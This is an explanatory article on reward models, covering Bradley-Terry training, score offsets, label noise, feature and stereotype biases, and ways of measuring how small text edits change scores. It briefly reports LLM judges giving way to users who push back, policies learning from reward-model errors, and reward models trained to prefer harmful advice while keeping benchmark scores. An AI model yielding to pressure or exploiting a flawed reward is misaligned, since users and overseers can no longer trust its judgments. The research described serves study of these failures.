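# Reward models as proxies for human preference, and how small text edits change their scores

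## What is a reward model, and what does its score mean?

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which predicts how much people would like the response. Developers use these scores to train other language models, pick the best of several candidate responses and filter training data. They rely on reward models because much of what people want from an AI assistant, such as tact or the right amount of detail, is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a rule. People can still say which of two responses they prefer, and a reward model learns from many such choices to score responses that nobody has rated.

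### From human choices to a trained model

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, gave the method its standard form. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors first wrote example responses, which OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors then ranked batches of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred response (the chosen one) and a less preferred one (the rejected one). OpenAI fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to these pairs. In the last step, the fine-tuned model, called the policy, wrote responses to new prompts. The reward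 model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

No person reads the responses in that last step. The reward model stands in for the contractors, and any mistake in its scores becomes something for the policy to learn. Partly for this reason, developers do not let the policy chase the score freely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective for a policy $\pi$ as

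$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $r$ the score. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from $\pi_{ref}$, the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The method that Rafailov and colleagues propose drops the separate reward model and reads an implicit score off the policy's own probabilities, but it relies on the same theory of preference.

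Ouyang and colleagues state that InstructGPT mostly reflects the preferences of their labelers and researchers, not any broader set of human values. Those labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which the researchers considered high for such a complex task. RLHF is only one stage of current training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and says preference training is used for matters of style and taste that are hard to quantify.

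### The Bradley-Terry model

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer, which would predict the next word, with one that outputs a single number at the end of the response. Training then needs a rule that connects these numbers to human choices. The most common rule comes from a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is $e$ raised to the power of a score, the result is

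$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the difference grows.

For a preference pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the difference $r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$ is the margin. The training loss, averaged over all pairs, is

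$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.31 at a margin of 1.0. At a margin of −0.5, where the model has the pair in the wrong order, it is 0.97. The magnitude of the curve's slope at any margin equals the probability that the model assigns to the wrong order. Training therefore adjusts the model strongly on pairs it ranks wrongly and very little on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this is logistic regression on score differences. Each label records which response won but not the contractor's reasons, so those reasons do not affect the loss.

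### Why the score has no common zero

Because the loss contains only differences, many sets of scores fit the same data equally well. Take any function $f$ of the prompt alone and add it to every score, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. The new margin is

$$r'(x,y_c) - r'(x,y_r) = r(x,y_c) + f(x) - r(x,y_r) - f(x) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

Adding a constant $f$ to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels, even if $f$ is different for every prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore cannot fix a common zero across prompts. If a poem scores 3 and an answer to a tax question scores 1, the training gives us no reason to call the poem the better response. A trained network does have a particular $f$, since the same weights score every prompt, but we can't use the comparisons to check whether it is sensible.

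In theory this does not harm RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by such an $f$ lead to the same optimal policy. That policy weights each response by $\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by the total over all responses to the prompt, so the extra factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ cancels. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, is also unaffected, because $f(x)$ shifts all n scores equally. But $f(x)$ becomes a problem when someone reads a score in isolation, for instance by blocking every response that falls below a fixed safety threshold. A single Bradley-Terry score does not correspond to a probability, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an additional calibration layer for such uses.

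Developers can shift the scores after training. Ouyang and colleagues added a constant so that their contractors' example responses scored zero on average. Using the same constant for every prompt changes the overall level but not the offsets between prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that nothing in the theory restricts comparisons to a single prompt, and that comparing responses across prompts can improve the quality of the labels. Such comparisons would also constrain the offsets, because $f(x)$ no longer cancels when the two responses answer different prompts.

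Another solution is to train on absolute ratings. People grade each response on a fixed scale, and the model learns to predict the grade $s$ by minimising the squared error $(r(x,y) - s)^2$. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared this regression approach with Bradley-Terry training on the same prompts and responses, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as the base for both. The regression model's scores typically fell within the range of the human ratings, from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). Their best Bradley-Terry model started from the weights of a regression model, but after Bradley-Terry training and a further step that extrapolated the change in weights, its scores ranged from −33.50 to 2.654. The researchers conclude that developers can filter data by an absolute cut-off only with the regression model.

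The fixed scale had little effect on accuracy. On RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*), the best regression model reached 93.0%, and the best Bradley-Terry model without that head start reached 92.7%. But ratings lose some detail. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

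### What a margin means

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to the same prompt, giving the chosen one 2.3 and the rejected one 1.3. The margin is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0) = 0.73$, so the model predicts that people would prefer the chosen response 73% of the time. If rewording the chosen response lowers its score by 1.5, to 0.8, the margin becomes −0.5 and the prediction falls to 38%. The rejected response now scores higher, which is called a flip. Best-of-n sampling between the two would return the rejected response, and a policy in training would earn more reward for producing it. If the rewording had lowered both scores by 1.5, the prediction would still be 73%.

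Whether a drop of that size causes a flip depends on the margin at the start:

| Margin before the edit | Predicted preference for chosen | Margin after a drop of 1.5 | Predicted preference for chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | −1.0 | 27% |
| 1.0 | 73% | −0.5 | 38% |
| 2.0 | 88% | 0.5 | 62% |
| 4.0 | 98% | 2.5 | 92% |

These percentages are predictions, and they may be badly calibrated. If a model is well calibrated, people would prefer the higher-scoring response in about 73 of every 100 pairs with a margin of 1.0. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench with four responses to most prompts. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for following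 precise instructions. A model can therefore rank responses well even if its margins imply inaccurate probabilities. The benchmark marks one response as correct, so the finding is more about correctness than about how a group of people would split between responses.

The conversion from margin to percentage also depends on the training loss. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted an extra term inside the logistic function, which was larger for pairs with a stronger human preference. A margin of 1.0 from a model trained with that loss does not convert to 73%. For a regression model, a difference of 1.0 is one point on the rating scale and does not correspond to a probability.

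### Scalar models, LLM judges and guard models

The models described so far are scalar reward models, which return a number without an explanation. An LLM judge is a language model that compares or grades responses in words, following instructions in its prompt. Lambert reproduces an influential judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It contains a user's question, two answers, and a list of qualities to consider, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The judge's instructions are to disregard the order and length of the answers and to write a short explanation, followed by a verdict for one answer or a tie. Developers also train models specifically for this work, called generative reward models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes them as models that first write a critique of a response and then produce a score based on the critique.

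A written judgment gives a human reviewer something to check, but it takes more computation than a scalar score. Wang and colleagues estimate that a scalar score takes about as much computation as generating one token (a word or piece of a word), while a judge that explains itself generates hundreds. Neither type is clearly more accurate. On the 2025 leaderboard of Malik and colleagues, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters came first with 84.1% and a judge with 72 billion came second with 82.1%. A judge that only picks a winner gives no score, so the effect of an edit has to be measured as a changed verdict or a shift in the probability that the model gives to each verdict.

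A guard model has the narrower job of labelling text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Well-known examples are Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that sorts both prompts and responses into safe, controversial and unsafe, with categories such as violence, self-harm and personal information. It learned from more than 1.19 million labelled examples, whereas a Bradley-Terry model learns from pairs. Its labels refer to one policy, so "unsafe" is supposed to mean the same thing on every prompt. But a guard model doesn't help choose between two safe answers of unequal quality. The roles can overlap, and the Qwen team also used its guard model as a source of reward in training.

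### Two tests for a small edit

When preparing that training data, the Qwen team paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of nearly identical wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the model would not learn to associate a word like "make" with danger. The one word that differs between these two prompts determines the label. Other one-word changes make no difference to anyone, and a good reward model has to handle both kinds of change.

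Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) distinguish robustness from sensitivity in *reWordBench*. Robustness means that scores stay similar when an edit preserves the meaning, while sensitivity concerns how scores respond when an edit changes it. Suppose a user asks where to keep raw chicken in the fridge, and the response is "Keep it below the salad, so that it cannot drip on food you will eat raw." Replacing "below" with "under" preserves the meaning, so the score should stay similar. Replacing "below" with "above" changes the meaning and creates a risk of food poisoning, so the score should fall. Adding an insult at the end also counts as a meaning-changing edit because it makes the text more toxic, even though the advice stays correct.

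Passing one test is little evidence that a model will pass the other. A function that scored every response zero would be perfectly steady under rewording but useless. A model whose score changed sharply with every change of word would react to "above", but it would also react to "under".

A robust reward model need not give a response exactly the same score after an edit that preserves its meaning. Wu and colleagues observe that quotation marks around a response don't change its meaning but arguably make its style worse, which could justify a lower score. They therefore mostly apply the same kind of edit to the chosen and the rejected response and check whether their ranking stays the same.

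Scores for different prompts have no common zero, which is another reason to look at rankings or margins when an edit changes the prompt. A reworded prompt is a new $x$, so $f(x)$ may change and shift both responses' scores by an amount that Bradley-Terry training never constrained. That shift cancels in the margin between two responses to the reworded prompt. When an edit changes only the response, the prompt stays the same, so the difference between the original and edited scores is itself a margin. A drop of 1.5 then amounts to a prediction that people would prefer the original about 82% of the time, which is hard to believe if the edit only replaced "below" with "under".

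## How closely do reward models match what people prefer?

Researchers commonly check reward models on unedited responses in two ways. They can use a benchmark to test whether a model gives its highest score to a response that the benchmark's makers have verified as correct, or they can test whether it picks the same response as a person who voted on the pair. Models do noticeably worse at matching human votes, which are closer to what the models are meant to predict.

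### Correct answers and human votes

RewardBench 2 mostly tests for correct answers. Malik and colleagues verified the labels for its 1,865 prompts without human votes, because the preferences behind such votes are subjective. For instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checks whether each response complies. For factual questions, two language models judge accuracy independently, and a response counts only if they agree. Most prompts have four responses, so guessing would succeed about 25% of the time.

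The leading model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, does much better in some domains than in others. It scores 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions. The Ties domain uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores. Skywork's model scores 81.2% on Ties, so it sometimes scores equally good answers very differently.

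*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models with human votes to find out how far the models' scores could be trusted. Its method for ranking language models, also called DualEval, combines such scores with benchmark results. The votes came from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and ties were left out. One reward model was Arena's own, which has 32 billion parameters and learned from more than five million human comparisons. The other was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public model with 8 billion parameters.

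| Domain | Arena's model agrees with the human vote | Public model agrees with the human vote |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Everyday requests | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Other expert knowledge | 71.5% | 65.5% |

The public model scores 78.4% on RewardBench 2, where it chooses among four responses. On Arena coding questions, where it chose between two, it agreed with human voters only slightly more often than chance. This is probably because a wrong response in RewardBench 2 contains a definite error, while two Arena answers may both be acceptable and differ only in ways that matter to some readers.

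Arena's model had an advantage because its training votes came from the same kind of users as the test votes. Some of the paper's researchers also work at Arena. The samples are small, ranging from 120 pairs in mathematics to 376 for everyday requests. The six-point gap on expert knowledge comes from 12 pairs out of 200, and the public model's result in mathematics has a margin of error of about eight points.

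The rankings still depended heavily on the choice of reward model. Li and colleagues ranked 18 language models by reward scores alone and calculated the correlation between that order and Arena's public leaderboards, with 1 meaning an identical order. In the three technical domains, the correlation was 0.85 to 0.87 for Arena's reward model and 0.25 to 0.54 for the public one.

### The ceiling on agreement

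No reward model can agree with every voter, because voters disagree with one another. Suppose a share $q$ of people would choose response A over response B. Two people picked at random then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

A perfect model would always predict the majority's choice. If a share $q$ of people prefer one response in a pair, the model would agree with a random person with probability $\max(q, 1-q)$. If every pair split people 84 to 16, two people would agree 73% of the time and the perfect model would agree with a person 84% of the time. If instead 46% of pairs were unanimous and the rest split evenly, two people would still agree 73% of the time, but the perfect model would reach only 73%. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so on data like theirs, the highest agreement a model could reach is between 73% and 84%.

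The ceiling is lower for HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time, which gives a ceiling between 63% and 75% by the same arithmetic. Whether an agreement rate of 72% is excellent or poor could therefore depend on the dataset.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly annotators hold their preferences. The experiment drew on research into choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched the option they chose. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and picked the better one from each. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had not picked, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They failed to object in 91% of cases, and 39 of the 50 missed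 all four switches.

In one case, a participant had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with the Devil. After the switch, the participant praised the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, for being specific and accurate. But in about a third of cases, participants' written reasons matched the response they had originally chosen, which suggests they had some memory of it.

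The switch suggests that many preferences between two pieces of AI text are weak enough for the same person to defend either one. It came after the vote, so it doesn't show that the votes were wrong. The votes before any switch give more direct evidence, as they matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time.

Collecting several votes per pair would reduce careless errors. It wouldn't help where people want different things, because a reward model gives each response one score for everyone. Wu cites earlier work in which people's preferences diverged for systematic reasons in more than 30% of examples. Labels can also be wrong because of bugs. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, had a scoring bug for months, and fixing it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

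Replacing annotators with LLM judges brings a different problem, because the judges can often be talked out of their choices. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between responses, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when Wu named their choice correctly, said the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time.

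### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To see how label errors affect training, Wu trained small reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. Accuracy on untouched test pairs fell by just 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%. With half the labels swapped, which leaves no information about preference, the smaller model's accuracy dropped 17.4 points to chance, so its accuracy with the original labels was only about 67%.

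The margins shrank much faster. The average margin between chosen and rejected responses fell by half when about 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model, and about 33% for the larger one. The Bradley-Terry model explains why accuracy can hide this. If a share $p$ of people prefer response A and a share $s$ of labels are swapped at random, the share of labels that favour A becomes

$$p' = s + (1-2s)\,p$$

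As long as the share of swapped labels, $s$, is below one half, the share of labels favouring A after swapping, $p'$, stays on the same side of 50% as the original share, $p$. A model that fits the corrupted labels perfectly would still rank every pair correctly, but with less confidence. For example, if a pair has a true margin of 2.0, 88% of people prefer A. With 30% of labels swapped, only 65% of labels favour A, which corresponds to a margin of 0.63.

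At a margin of 0.63, an edit that lowers A's score by 1.5 would flip the ranking. Evidence on length suggests that label errors don't shrink the effect of every edit in proportion to the margin, so a smaller margin can make rankings easier to flip. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped, while the margins between good and bad responses shrank.

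With half the labels swapped, the ordinary correlation with length fell back to 0.15, because the scores had moved close together. The rank correlation, which ignores the size of the differences, reached 0.39, so even a model trained on random labels ordered responses partly by length. The paper's main text compares 0.16 with 0.39, but these are different measures, which makes the increase hard to judge.

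Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu swapped 30% of labels only among the pairs with the smallest margins, where annotators are most likely to be unsure. The smaller model trained on these labels ranked 40% of test pairs in the opposite order from the model trained on the original labels. Swapping the same number of labels among the clearest pairs reversed only 23%. Accuracy on a noisy test set is a poor indicator of such changes. With 10% of labels swapped at random, 11% of pairs changed order, although accuracy fell by less than a point.

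The corrupted models were also worse at choosing responses. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used best-of-n to pick among them, then graded the winners with the reward model trained on the original labels. The model trained on half-swapped labels picked no better than chance. Its own scores for the winners still rose steadily as n increased, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen an apparent improvement. The grader was another reward model, not a person, so the test gives limited evidence about quality for readers.

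### Which features earn a higher score

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF with unaltered labels. They compared two versions of an open reward model with 435 million parameters from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. The earlier version had learned from question answering, summaries and synthetic instructions. The later version had also learned from HH-RLHF, so the difference between the two shows roughly what HH-RLHF changed.

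The researchers ran both versions on all 160,800 pairs in the dataset. They also had GPT-4 Turbo label every response for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the qualities that the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17 included surface features such as eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression then estimated how much each feature adds to the score:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

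Here $t$ is a prompt with one of its responses, and $t(\tau)$ is 1 if it has feature $\tau$ and 0 if not. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is the estimated change in score associated with that feature when the other labels stay the same. The term $\alpha_i$ is a separate constant for each pair, which absorbs the prompt's offset $f(x)$.

The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version to 2.09 in the later one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 2.09 is a prediction that 89% of people would prefer the harmless response. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, which still corresponds to a prediction that 69% would prefer the eloquent response. Training on HH-RLHF clearly made the model reward harmlessness, but it still rewards eloquence.

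These coefficients describe associations, so adding eloquence to a response would not necessarily raise its score by 0.81. Eloquent responses may also be clearer or better informed in ways that the 19 labels don't capture. Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

Agreement with the human labels rose from 57% in the earlier version to 74% in the later one. That overall gain combines improvements on some pairs with losses on others:

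| Earlier version | Later version | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sided with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with human label | Agrees | 26% | 74% |
| Agrees | Agrees | 48% | 86% |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | 18% | 34% |
| Agrees | Disagrees | 8% | 47% |

The later version disagrees with the human label on 26% of pairs, including 8% that the earlier version ranked correctly. In the paper's abstract, the 26% applies only to parts of the dataset where the language model that assigned the labels disagreed with people, but the calculation in the main text covers all pairs.

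Some of that 26% disagreement probably comes from mistaken human labels. GPT-4 Turbo detected no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two responses in 73% of pairs, and the researchers who read them confirmed that many were hard to tell apart. Where GPT-4 Turbo did detect a difference, its preference usually matched the reward model's on the pairs that stayed wrong, although two language models can share a bias. The reward model's 74% agreement rate is near the top of the 63% to 75% range estimated above for this dataset, but it had trained on these pairs and may have memorised some of the noise in the labels. Wu's smaller model reached only about 67% on pairs it had not seen.

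The researchers then had another language model, Mistral 7B, rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. They checked the rewrites with a text-similarity model. Agreement with human labels fell from 74% to 71%. With about 1,600 pairs, the margin of error is around two points, so the drop is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Only one of the five tracked features, sentiment, had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the model newly misranked a pair rose by a factor of 1.13 when the chosen response became less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 when the rejected response became more positive. (The paper's text attributes the second figure to chosen responses, but the formula beside it refers to rejected ones.) These effects are small, since either would raise a 10% chance of misranking to about 11%. They also concern one small, old model,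 and *reWordBench* later tested a much wider range of rewordings on stronger models.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Human labels only cover responses that someone has written. To see more of what reward models have learned, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, 2025) scored every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model had about 128,000 or 256,000 answers to score, depending on its vocabulary. They tested ten open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top 20 on the original RewardBench.

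Even models from the same developer gave very different rankings. A model built on Gemma 2 ranked "LOVE" first and gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. A model built on Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" first, and its lowest-scoring answers were mostly fragments of computer code, though "homosexuals" was also near the bottom. The researchers suggest that words for minority groups appear often in rejected training examples, so models learn to give low scores to those words regardless of context.

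Changes as trivial as capitalization also changed the Llama model's scores considerably. It gave "LOVE" 3.25, "Love" 2.67 and "love" 2.28. The gap of almost 1.0 between "LOVE" and "love" amounts to a prediction that about 72% of people would prefer "LOVE". For the Gemma model, the same gap was only about 0.2 to 0.3.

The researchers also found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After they accounted for how positive each word is, this effect remained statistically significant in five of the ten models for the question about the greatest thing, and in eight for a question about the worst thing ever. The underlying language model learns word frequency long before it is trained on any human comparisons. A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), found that ten leading open reward models differ significantly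 in the values they reward, and linked these differences to the language models they were built on.

To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between things such as bike lanes and sliced bread. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million comparisons there. The researchers compared the resulting human ranking with each model's ranking using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

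The models resembled one another more than they resembled the website's users. The average $\tau$ between people and models was 0.29, which means they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. The average between one model and another was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. Some of the roughly 7,500 items ranked very differently among people and models. "Universe" came first among people and had an average rank of 320 among models, while "Black people" was around 200th among people and 6,591st among models.

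EloEverything's users are an unrepresentative group of volunteers who see pictures and choose by personal taste, and nobody trains reward models to rank Wikipedia topics. The 65% figure is therefore weak evidence about ordinary responses. The differences between models are harder to dismiss because all ten were given the same question.

### Does a high safety score mean safe preferences?

Some developers split a reward model's score into named parts to make the model easier to check. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model, scores 19 qualities separately, such as helpfulness, honesty and safety, and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. The names are useful only if each score responds to the quality it is named after.

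It is difficult to test with ordinary preference data whether part of a reward model measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Safer responses are often also more honest and better written, so a part that responded only to good writing could appear to measure safety. A part that measures safety correctly, meanwhile, would do badly on pairs where people chose a response for its humour or detail. A fair test needs pairs that differ in one quality and are otherwise as similar as possible.

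The same difficulty affects reward models whose benchmark results include a safety score. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), first posted as *Misaligned by Reward*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez converted existing tests of safety, morality and bias into preference pairs. They tested 27 models on these pairs and studied five in depth, including ArmoRM. Each of the five ranked the safe response above the unsafe one in 84% to 92% of pairs. Four of them did worst on discrimination, with accuracy between 76% and 86%.

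To look at discrimination more closely, the researchers used StereoSet, where each pair contains a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same text. One of the five, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, looks neutral overall, because it preferred the stereotypical continuation in 51% of pairs. Its results by type of stereotype were less even:

| Type of stereotype | Share of pairs where the stereotype scored higher |
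|---|---|
| Gender | 64% |
| Profession | 58% |
| Race | 43% |
| Religion | 40% |

Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 scored gender stereotypes significantly higher than their opposites, and none showed a significant difference in the other direction.

A second test, WinoGender, changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's job, so it resembles a small edit. The Skywork model scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs. ArmoRM had almost no preference for either gender on this test, but it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models on StereoSet. Two tests of gender bias can therefore give opposite impressions of the same model.

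The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to complete the sentence, between 9% and 32% of the WinoGender decisions changed, and the Skywork model's preference for male versions fell from 73% to 61%. On a test of everyday moral judgment, a similar change raised the accuracy of one 70-billion-parameter model from 39% to nearly 100%, so its low score had come from the format of the question rather than a lack of moral knowledge.

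Standard benchmarks only partly predict these results. Across 24 models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to be more accurate on the safety, morality and ethics tests (rank correlation 0.80). RewardBench scores had almost no correlation with the size of gender bias on WinoGender (−0.09). The 0.80 correlation also depends on combining dedicated reward models with policies that supply an implicit score. Among the 13 dedicated reward models alone, it was 0.48 and no longer statistically significant.

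*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) shows that a reward model can score well on a benchmark overall and still prefer harmful advice. The researchers trained reward models on a narrow set of preferences for harmful responses, then tested them on harmful advice in other areas. Two models built on Llama preferred the harmful advice in 86% to 97% of pairs. Their overall benchmark scores fell by less than 5.5 points, and both still scored higher than an unmodified reward model built on Qwen.

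## How is the effect of a small edit measured?

Researchers measure the effect of a small edit by comparing a reward model's scores before and after it, since benchmark results for unedited responses don't show how the scores would change. They start with a set of preference pairs and record the model's scores. Then they apply an edit to the prompt, to one response or to both, check that the edit did what they intended, and score the edited text with the same model. Choices such as which pairs to include and how many edits to try on each can change the result considerably, so two studies that both report a flip rate may have measured different things.

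### Scores, margins, flips and accuracy

There are four common ways to express the effect of an edit:

| Measure | Calculation | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Score change | Edited score minus original score, for one response | Whether the other response's score moved too |
| Margin change | Margin after the edit minus margin before | Whether the ranking changed |
| Flip rate | Share of pairs whose ranking reversed | Large changes that stop short of a flip, and whether a flip was an error or a correction |
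| Drop in ranking accuracy | Accuracy before the edit minus accuracy after | Flips in opposite directions, which cancel out |

Suppose a model ranks 700 of 1,000 pairs correctly. An edit flips 70 of those pairs to the wrong order and 60 of the other 300 to the right order. Accuracy falls only from 70% to 69%, but the flip rate is 13%.

An edit can even raise a model's accuracy. When Wu and colleagues added meaningless phrases such as "and true is true" to prompts and responses, the accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter model rose from 71% to 83%. At least 12% of its rankings must have flipped, but the edit looks beneficial if only accuracy is measured.

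Raw score changes are not comparable between models because each model has its own scale. A drop of 1.5 is more than a third of the score range of the HelpSteer2 regression model described earlier, but only about 4% of the range of its Bradley-Terry counterpart.

Wu and colleagues pass raw scores through the logistic function $\sigma$ to put different models on one scale from 0 to 1. The size of a rescaled change then depends on the model's arbitrary zero point. For example, an edit that lowers the raw score from 1 to −1 lowers the rescaled score from 0.73 to 0.27. If we add 5 to all of the model's scores, its preferences stay the same, but the same edit lowers the rescaled score only from 0.998 to 0.982. Researchers can avoid this by applying $\sigma$ to the margin, where the added constant cancels, or by dividing the score change by the standard deviation of the model's scores.

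### Checking what the edit changed

All four measures are misleading if the edit changed more than the researchers intended. Researchers know exactly what changed when they use a fixed template, such as adding quotation marks, but if a language model rewrites the text, they have to check for unintended changes.

For some automatic edits, such as translating a text into Spanish and back, Wu and colleagues kept only results that a text-similarity model scored at 0.7 or higher against the original. This filter removes badly garbled text, but a sentence in which "below" has become "above" shares nearly all its words with the original and could easily pass. For their paraphrases, they relied on instructions to the rewriter and small manual checks, which they acknowledge don't guarantee the same meaning.

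People can also read a random sample of the edits, which should include edits that didn't cause a flip. If readers check only the flips, they will remove invalid edits from the flips but not from the other pairs, which makes the flip rate too low.

### RATE: comparing two rewrites

Isolating the effect of one quality, such as positive sentiment, is even harder. A naive method compares the average score of positive responses with that of negative ones. If the negative responses also contain more typos, the difference includes the effect of the typos. Asking a language model to reverse the sentiment and change nothing else doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may also correct the typos.

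Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting each response twice:

1. They label each response by whether it has the quality of interest.
2. A language model rewrites the response to reverse that quality.
3. The language model rewrites the result to restore the quality.
4. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the researchers subtract the score of the version without the quality from the score of the version with it.
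5. They average these differences over all responses.

If $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ is a rewrite of response $y$ that has the quality and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is one that lacks it, the difference for a response that originally had the quality is

$$\delta = r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

The formula does not use the original text's score. The two texts it compares have both been through the rewriter, so the rewriter's incidental changes, such as fixing typos, should affect both scores about equally and cancel out.

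To test the method, the researchers measured the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should make no difference to the score. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the rewriter. One review with typos scored −7.6. The first rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel, had no typos, and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that a vowel lowers the score by 2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives the expected effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

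Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate, RATE, is correct on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must not depend on the quality under study. Some of the paper's own examples probably break the first assumption. To make a response about a criminal justice degree more negative, GPT-4o changed what the degree is "able" to do to what it is "unable" to do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. RATE attributes that whole difference to sentiment, although the negative version also made a different factual claim.

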